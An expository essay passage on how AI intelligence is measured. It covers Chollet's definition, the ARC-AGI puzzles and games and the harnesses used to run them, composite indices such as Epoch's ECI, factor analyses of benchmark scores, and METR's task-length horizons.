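Changing the questions can expose a shortcut, but it doesn't show how much practice a system needed to succeed. BERT needed 30,000 extra examples to do well on HANS, and people need none. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a test of intelligence should measure this difference. He wrote that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. IBM's programmers built extensive chess knowledge into Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 got its skill from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Neither system could have played noughts and crosses without new programming or training.

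### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks, given the knowledge it started with and the practice it received. Legg and Hutter's definition rewards success across many environments, while Chollet's also counts what the success cost. In simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × G ÷ (P + E) ]

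| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the level of skill the system has to reach on a task |
| w | how much the tester values that task |
| Σ p | a sum over the courses of practice that would bring the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p |
| G | generalization difficulty: how much of the solution goes beyond what the practice examples require |
| P | priors: how much of the solution the system had before it practised |
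| E | experience: how much information about the solution it got from practice |

Suppose two systems reach the same level on one task, so an ordinary benchmark would give them equal scores. G is 0.6 and P is 0.1 for both, but the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second needed 0.9. The first then scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, and the second scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6.

Nobody has calculated I for an actual model. Chollet measures G, P and E by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find that length. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), to roughly control these quantities. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have at a very early age, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver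 sees only a few examples of it.

In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first example is a grid with a blue shape of three squares and a red shape of five. The solved version keeps only the red shape. The second example has a red shape of two squares and a green shape of six, and the solved version keeps only the green one. The test grid has a blue shape of seven squares and a yellow shape of two. The rule "keep the red shape" fits the first example but not the second, while "keep the larger shape" fits both. The answer is therefore a grid with only the blue shape. The solver has to get every square right.

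### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for five years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse, with GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Chollet believed that an LLM that answers directly can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, so making it bigger would not help with a rule it had never seen.

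That year he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which offered over $1 million in prizes and set a target score of 85%. He also said in an interview that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from other approaches. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) described the benchmark as unbeaten on 5 December 2024, when the best score was 55.5%.

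Fifteen days later, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles from a semi-private set. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize estimated that the first run cost about $20 a puzzle, which made the second about $3,400 a puzzle. It later raised its estimate for the second run to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle. Paying a person to do the same work would have cost about $5 a puzzle.

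Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, but he did not think it was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The result was consistent with his earlier view, since o3 reasoned at length about each puzzle before answering. The foundation reports that LLMs without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But o3 was an LLM with further training, built by the company he had accused of delaying AGI, so the result counts against his remark about lost years.

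The o3 score is harder to interpret using Chollet's formula. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, which Chollet had published so that systems could learn the format. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped.

Chollet's formula has no term for money or computation, but ARC Prize treats cost as part of intelligence. It writes on its *Leaderboard* page that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". A critic could reasonably object that Chollet defined a different kind of efficiency, by which a student who learns chess from ten games has learned efficiently even if the lessons were expensive.

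### ARC-AGI-2

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet predicted that o3 could score below 30% on the next version even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would still score over 95%. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles combined several rules or applied them in sequence. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the old ones.

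The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives scores of 3% for o3 at its medium setting and 60% for the average person. Chollet was right about o3, although the version OpenAI had released by then was different from the one tested in December. His figure for people was too high for the average person, but he had given it for a smart person.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. The winning team, from Nvidia, trained a small model with four billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then adjusted it to each test puzzle's examples before answering. The large commercial models beat that score within weeks, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 45% in November.

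The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on ARC-like puzzles. As evidence, it cites a line in Gemini's reasoning that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These numbers match the colour code in ARC's puzzle files, though the prompt had not mentioned ARC or given the code. Gemini's training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. The foundation also describes how a company could deliberately train a model this way. The model would generate new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and the company would train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few puzzle rules would be new to it.

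A model's knowledge of the colour code doesn't show how many points it gained from practice, but it does fit Chollet's 2019 argument that developers can use training data to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Anyone can explain any success this way after the fact, however, so the claim needs a test that practice on the old puzzles would not help with.

The same report goes further, claiming that these models' reasoning depends on how much they know about a subject and that human reasoning does not. The claim about humans is doubtful. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about who may drink beer, although the logic is the same.

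### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group tested whether a model that solves such puzzles has found the rule the designer had in mind, which the scores don't measure. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles they had built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%.

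In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as numbers or as a picture, with or without the ability to run Python programs. They had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

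When the grids were given as numbers, the best models were as accurate as people. But their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and many relied on superficial features of the grid. The invented puzzle above shows how this can happen. If blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4, "keep the colour with the higher number" fits both examples but gives the wrong answer on the test grid, where the small shape is yellow. If the larger shape had been yellow, this rule and the intended one would both have given the right answer, and the score would not have shown which one the model used.

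When given pictures, the models scored far lower, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the ideas when they worked from pictures, while overstating it in the other format.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its grid, and people also explain their choices badly. The human rules also came only from puzzles people had solved correctly, which makes those rules look better. An unintended rule isn't always a mistake, either. A model that receives digits can notice which digit is larger as easily as a person notices which shape is bigger, and both rules fit everything the model has been shown. The objection to the number rule is that it would fail on the next puzzle about size, so Beger and colleagues' finding implies that these models would do worse on variants,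 which can be tested.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a small block move, discover that it can't pass through grey squares, and only later work out that the block has to reach a particular corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

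The designers wanted practice on one game to help little with the others. They rejected pairs of games if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the 110 private ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

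For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions the AI system takes to finish, a, with the number used by a good but not exceptional human player, h. The level score is (h ÷ a)², with a limit on the reward for beating the human. If h is 10, a system that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, which total 15. A system that matched the human on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

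The scoring counts actions in order to penalise blind trial and error. This gives "efficiency" a third meaning, since the term referred to information in the formula and to money on the leaderboard. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't count computation, so a system can compute for hours before one move without losing a point. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a system can match people's efficiency without having learned the same abstractions, a problem Beger and colleagues found in the older puzzles.

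At launch, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. In February, Chollet had predicted that AI would master the games in about a year, or sooner if the big companies trained for them directly. The early results gave no sign of this, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, as the foundation reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### The two settings

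In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the score scandalous because the model was so good at other things and the games look easy to people. It drew on Chollet's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, and crystallized intelligence, what one has already learned.

OpenAI was puzzled too, because the same model had solved an old problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributed much of the model's poor performance to the benchmark's official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves, the grids and its short replies. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096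 squares, so the record had room for at most 42 grids.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The public games are easier, so the tripling doesn't apply directly to the 7.8% from the semi-private set. Hacker News commenter intenex quoted a scorecard for OpenAI's next model, which included an estimate of roughly 30% for Sol with the better memory.

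OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who took 1.44 times as many actions as the human standard on every level would get that score (1 ÷ 1.44² = 0.48). So a model can score well below 100% and still play as efficiently as the average tester.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further with the harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose to 95%. But the team could study those games while designing the harness, and it replayed the games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

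### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two sets of results for the semi-private games, one from the standard harness and one from a provider adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter, which works through OpenAI's interface, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long records.

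| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost to nearest $1,000) | Provider adapter (cost to nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

More reasoning made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The most likely explanation is that a model without access to its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort repeating it. This would also explain why the better scores cost less.

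Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. With reasoning off, there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the game may explain much of the gain. OpenAI published only the combined effect of its two settings on Sol, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

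Constantin was right to criticise a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models had used different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, because Astra also scored much higher than Sol when both used the same harness. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With the adapter, Sol scored an estimated 30% or so and Astra 99.9%.

### Which number measures the model

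The foundation had explained in March that it wanted a plain harness because people can put their own intelligence into the software around a model, and the score then partly measures those people. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one unfamiliar game, but the model stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such designs don't carry over to new problems and that a future AGI won't need them. Using a single harness also lets the foundation compare companies on equal terms, while outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning that an adapter preserves.

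The standard harness is arguably a useful test in its own right, because deciding what to write down is part of handling an unfamiliar problem. A person with a poor memory can do very well by taking good notes. By December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the same restriction, so a capable model can still score well despite it.

The case for the adapter is that it contains no advice about the games. It only lets a model remember what it saw and thought from one move to the next, as the human players in San Francisco could. OpenAI trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness removes something they normally rely on. The Duke result also supports this case more than the foundation acknowledged, because a model that scores 97.1% with help and 0% without it already had most of the required ability.

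On balance, 99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra learns a new game, because the human players who set the standard had working memories. The 62.7% score better reflects how well Astra works from its own notes and how it compares with other companies' models. It may also become harder to separate a model from its harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studies models that redesign the software around them, and if a model wrote its own adapter, the model should get the credit.

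The choice of harness doesn't settle whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense. Counting actions measures the experience a system needs during the game, but E in his formula also includes relevant experience from training. The score is remarkable if Astra had seen nothing like these games, but much of it came from training if OpenAI trained Astra on a million similar ones. Outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth, but they could learn more by testing Astra on games written after its training ended, by designers with quite different habits.

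Chollet treated the result as real progress. On Hacker News, another participant quoted him as saying it had come about twice as fast as he expected, and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he had brought forward his forecast for AGI. This is to his credit, since his February prediction would have made it easy to dismiss the result as companies training for the test.

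He didn't conclude that AGI had arrived, but intenex argued that it effectively had, because Astra had passed the most famous test designed to measure progress towards it. Someone replied that ARC was meant as a series of tests that people find easy and current AI finds hard, and that passing one wouldn't show that AGI had arrived. Chollet had made a similar point in 2024, when he wrote that we will know AGI has arrived once nobody can devise such tests any more. On this view, a high score on one version is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. A low score on a new version is also weak evidence about a model's general ability, because the designers chose tasks that AI found hard.

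### Marcus and the symbolic notes

The foundation noticed that Astra turned each game into compact notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded the level, the direction of a central hub, the lengths of several moving parts and what each control did. Gary Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, in which separate symbols stand for objects and rules connect them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now made and used such models.

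Marcus deserves some of the credit. The notes are symbolic by any ordinary standard, and many of his opponents had dismissed the idea that symbols mattered. But he had argued both that intelligent systems need symbolic models and that LLMs wouldn't acquire them just by growing and training further. Astra's notes support the first claim. They may count against the second if the network learned to write them in training, rather than relying on separate machinery that OpenAI built in for handling symbols. OpenAI hadn't disclosed which was the case, and Marcus complained that he didn't know how the system worked. The standard harness also strongly favors compact notes, because the model retains nothing else.

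Marcus doubted that the ability would be robust and expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. He said that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but no proof of AGI. A year earlier, he had counted GPT-5's poor result on ARC-AGI-2 against the model. These positions are consistent if passing is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. A fairer test of his view would be to predict which tasks Astra would fail. He partly did this by asking whether it could make progress on any of ten tasks from a bet he had made in 2024 with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had yet achieved any of them.

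### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't use the big companies' models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, up from 24% the previous year. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56%, but that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

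Designers' choices contribute a lot to these systems' scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards with an open-source model. Its agents tried out short series of moves and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder attributes the scores to many such design choices combined, none of them decisive alone. Under Chollet's definition, some of the designers' ingenuity counts as part of P, the knowledge a system has before it starts.

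The commercial models still showed a wide gap between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Alexis Fox and colleagues won the prize for the best paper. Their method lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it has seen and done. Fox also worked on the Duke harness.

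The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. Earlier versions compared AI with untrained members of the public, and it may be hard to find tasks that require real invention but that ordinary people can finish in twenty minutes.

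## Putting ability on one scale: composite scores and task length

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests one family of games, so a sceptic can argue that the model is good at those games and little else. Researchers can respond by combining many different tests into one score. They then have to decide how much each test counts, and that choice can change which model ranks first.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

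Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected the seventy definitions of intelligence, proposed a composite of every possible test in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every such environment that a computer program could simulate.

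Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so simple environments count the most. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned all the reward in the first and none in the second would score 0.125, while an agent that earned half the reward in both would score 0.078.

Nobody can calculate the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no general method can find the shortest program for an environment. The second problem also prevents anyone from calculating Chollet's measure. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness tried approximating the sum by running simple agents in a random sample of environments. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unusual language can give almost any agent a very high or very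 low score, and they concluded that the measure is subjective.

The formula is purely behavioural because it counts only success. Block's look-up table would get the same score as a person who gave the same answers.

### Joining up different tests

Practical composites use the benchmarks that exist. A plain average works badly, because developers report different benchmarks for different models, and 50% on a hard exam may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Examiners in schools have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory, a statistical method for estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Its usual formula is:

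expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model should score 50% when C equals D.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, the model is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the second's, so the second is 20 points harder. If model A took only the first benchmark and scored 73%, and model B took only the second and scored 50%, then B is 10 points more capable than A, even though its percentage is lower and the two models never took the same test.

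Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach behind the index, one version of which covered 41 benchmarks. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and includes a model only if it has at least four informative scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

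In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. A five-point lead means very different things on different benchmarks. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, which gives these expected scores:

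| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 very well but can't separate the two at the bottom of the table. An index built only from such tests would stop separating the strongest models, so Epoch has to keep adding harder ones.

Small differences in the index are also uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, but a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the assumptions that the benchmarks are the right ones and that a single number can describe a model.

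Other composites use different tasks and rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The consultancy SemiAnalysis put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that they left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the fields where the best models would matter most. That choice makes sense for an investor, but it makes the result a poor measure of how general a model's ability is.

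### How much better is ten points better?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this. It accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, but argues that benchmark data may only rank models without showing how much better one is than another. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally would matter far more than any later improvement.

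The objection is right about the units. Someone could stretch the upper half of Epoch's scale, adjust the fitted curve to match, and fit every benchmark score just as well. The models would stay in the same order, but progress at the top would look faster.

The choice of scale can affect how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of the tasks that models can finish, which is measured in different units, shows a similar acceleration, so the speedup is unlikely to come only from the choice of scale. But it may not extend to all abilities. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models intensively.

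### The common factor

Epoch compares its index to an IQ test, which is meant to capture one broad ability behind many skills. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Epoch's formula assumes a single capability, so getting one number for each model isn't evidence that such a capability exists; that evidence has to come from how the models' benchmark scores correlate.

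Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, and Kearns reviews three attempts to explain why. The basic model is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one system's benchmark scores, f is the list of its levels on a few hidden abilities, L is a table of how much each score depends on each ability, and e is the error.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 LLMs on 34 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used 591 models from a public leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.73. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80% of the variation among 77 models.

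The common factor in LLM scores is larger than the general factor in people, which usually accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. This doesn't show that LLMs have more general intelligence than humans, because the factor describes differences between models, not the make-up of any one of them. If every model failed at counting coffee mugs, no correlation would change, so a strong common factor is compatible with the jagged pattern of skills that Mitchell describes.

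A common factor doesn't require a common ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if each draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. For LLMs, size is a more obvious possible explanation. The models Burnell studied ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Larger models might likewise be better at everything for unrelated reasons.

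The evidence on how much model size explains these factors is mixed. In Burnell's data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In Ilić and Gignac's, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. In Kearns's model, which separates size from ability, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method.

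Kearns is right that a factor which mostly tracks the number of parameters shouldn't be called intelligence without further argument. But removing the influence of size may remove something real. A bigger engine makes a car both faster and better at climbing hills. Among cars with equally powerful engines, speed and climbing ability might hardly correlate, but engine power would still explain why some cars are better at both. If larger networks are better at many things because they learn more general methods, then size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the results. Correlations alone can't distinguish this from the case where larger networks store more separate skills.

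Similar training could also explain why models' scores on different tests are correlated. Companies train their models on much the same web text, then train them further on the same valuable skills, mainly programming and mathematics. Many entries on public leaderboards are adapted from the same few models, and Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 entries before removing near-duplicates. Children at one school might also have correlated marks in history and chemistry because some had missed a year, even if learning history didn't help anyone with chemistry.

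Scores in different subjects diverge somewhat where companies' priorities differ. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The forum post *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

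Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from another correlation. They could train networks of equal size on different mixtures of subjects and test whether extra training in one subject improved performance in the others. Improvement across many subjects would support the idea of a general ability, but if the gains were narrow, that would suggest that the common factor mostly reflects what companies choose to train models on.

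### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues started from a theory of human abilities rather than benchmark scores. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities that Freiesleben also wanted to start from, gave each one ten points, and adapted the kinds of tests psychologists use on people.

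| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores is more useful than the total because it shows that GPT-5 had full marks for school subjects and none for storing new memories. A benchmark of exam questions would not reveal this gap. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide it by giving models very long inputs, so that a model can reread what it should have learned. The provider adapter for ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by preserving a model's reasoning from move to move.

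The equal weights are hard to defend except as a convention. They make a gain in auditory processing worth as much as the same gain in reasoning. Adding the scores also lets strength in one area make up for a complete absence in another. Fares Fourati objected to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and proposed a formula that penalises uneven profiles, which lowered GPT-5's score to about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen the problem. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, a comparison that doesn't fit well with simple addition, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

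However, some people with brain injuries can't form new long-term memories but reason and converse normally. Fourati's correction would rate them far below their evident intelligence, because it severely lowers the overall score for a single zero. How heavily a gap should count depends on whether the score is meant to measure what a system could do in a job or how well it thinks.

Critics also question applying categories of human ability to machines. Psychologists derived these ten abilities from the way test scores vary among people, and machines' scores need not vary in the same way. Ilić and Gignac tested this by assigning benchmarks to abilities from the same theory, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They couldn't get an acceptable statistical fit until they dropped most of the divisions between abilities. So a model's "reasoning" score may not predict the same things as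 a person's.

That result is a serious problem for anyone who reads the ten scores as ten separate faculties inside a model. It is less of a problem for the definition, which only needs a reasonably complete list of what an educated adult can do, even if the machine's own abilities are organised quite differently. But abilities that don't vary between people don't show up in correlations, so a list based on how people differ will omit what nearly everyone can do, which may include working out which red button someone meant on a dishwasher.

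### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who developed the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

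METR pays people with relevant experience to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and records their times. Models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time t as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon h as the capability. For example, a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to be right 80% of the time could only give it tasks of up to about 48 minutes.

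A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. The model can't necessarily do everything a person can do in 4 hours. The people METR times are usually new to the project, and in 2025 METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

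The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes hours, so even a cheap computer would have a very long time horizon on a set of such problems. METR's results are informative because its tasks require a mixture of skills, including planning and finding one's own mistakes, but the results are limited to software.

In November 2026, METR published results from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

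The estimate of 27 hours is much less certain than the trend. METR needed new tasks because the models could already do nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that when METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to be hard for the model, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing specialists on two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

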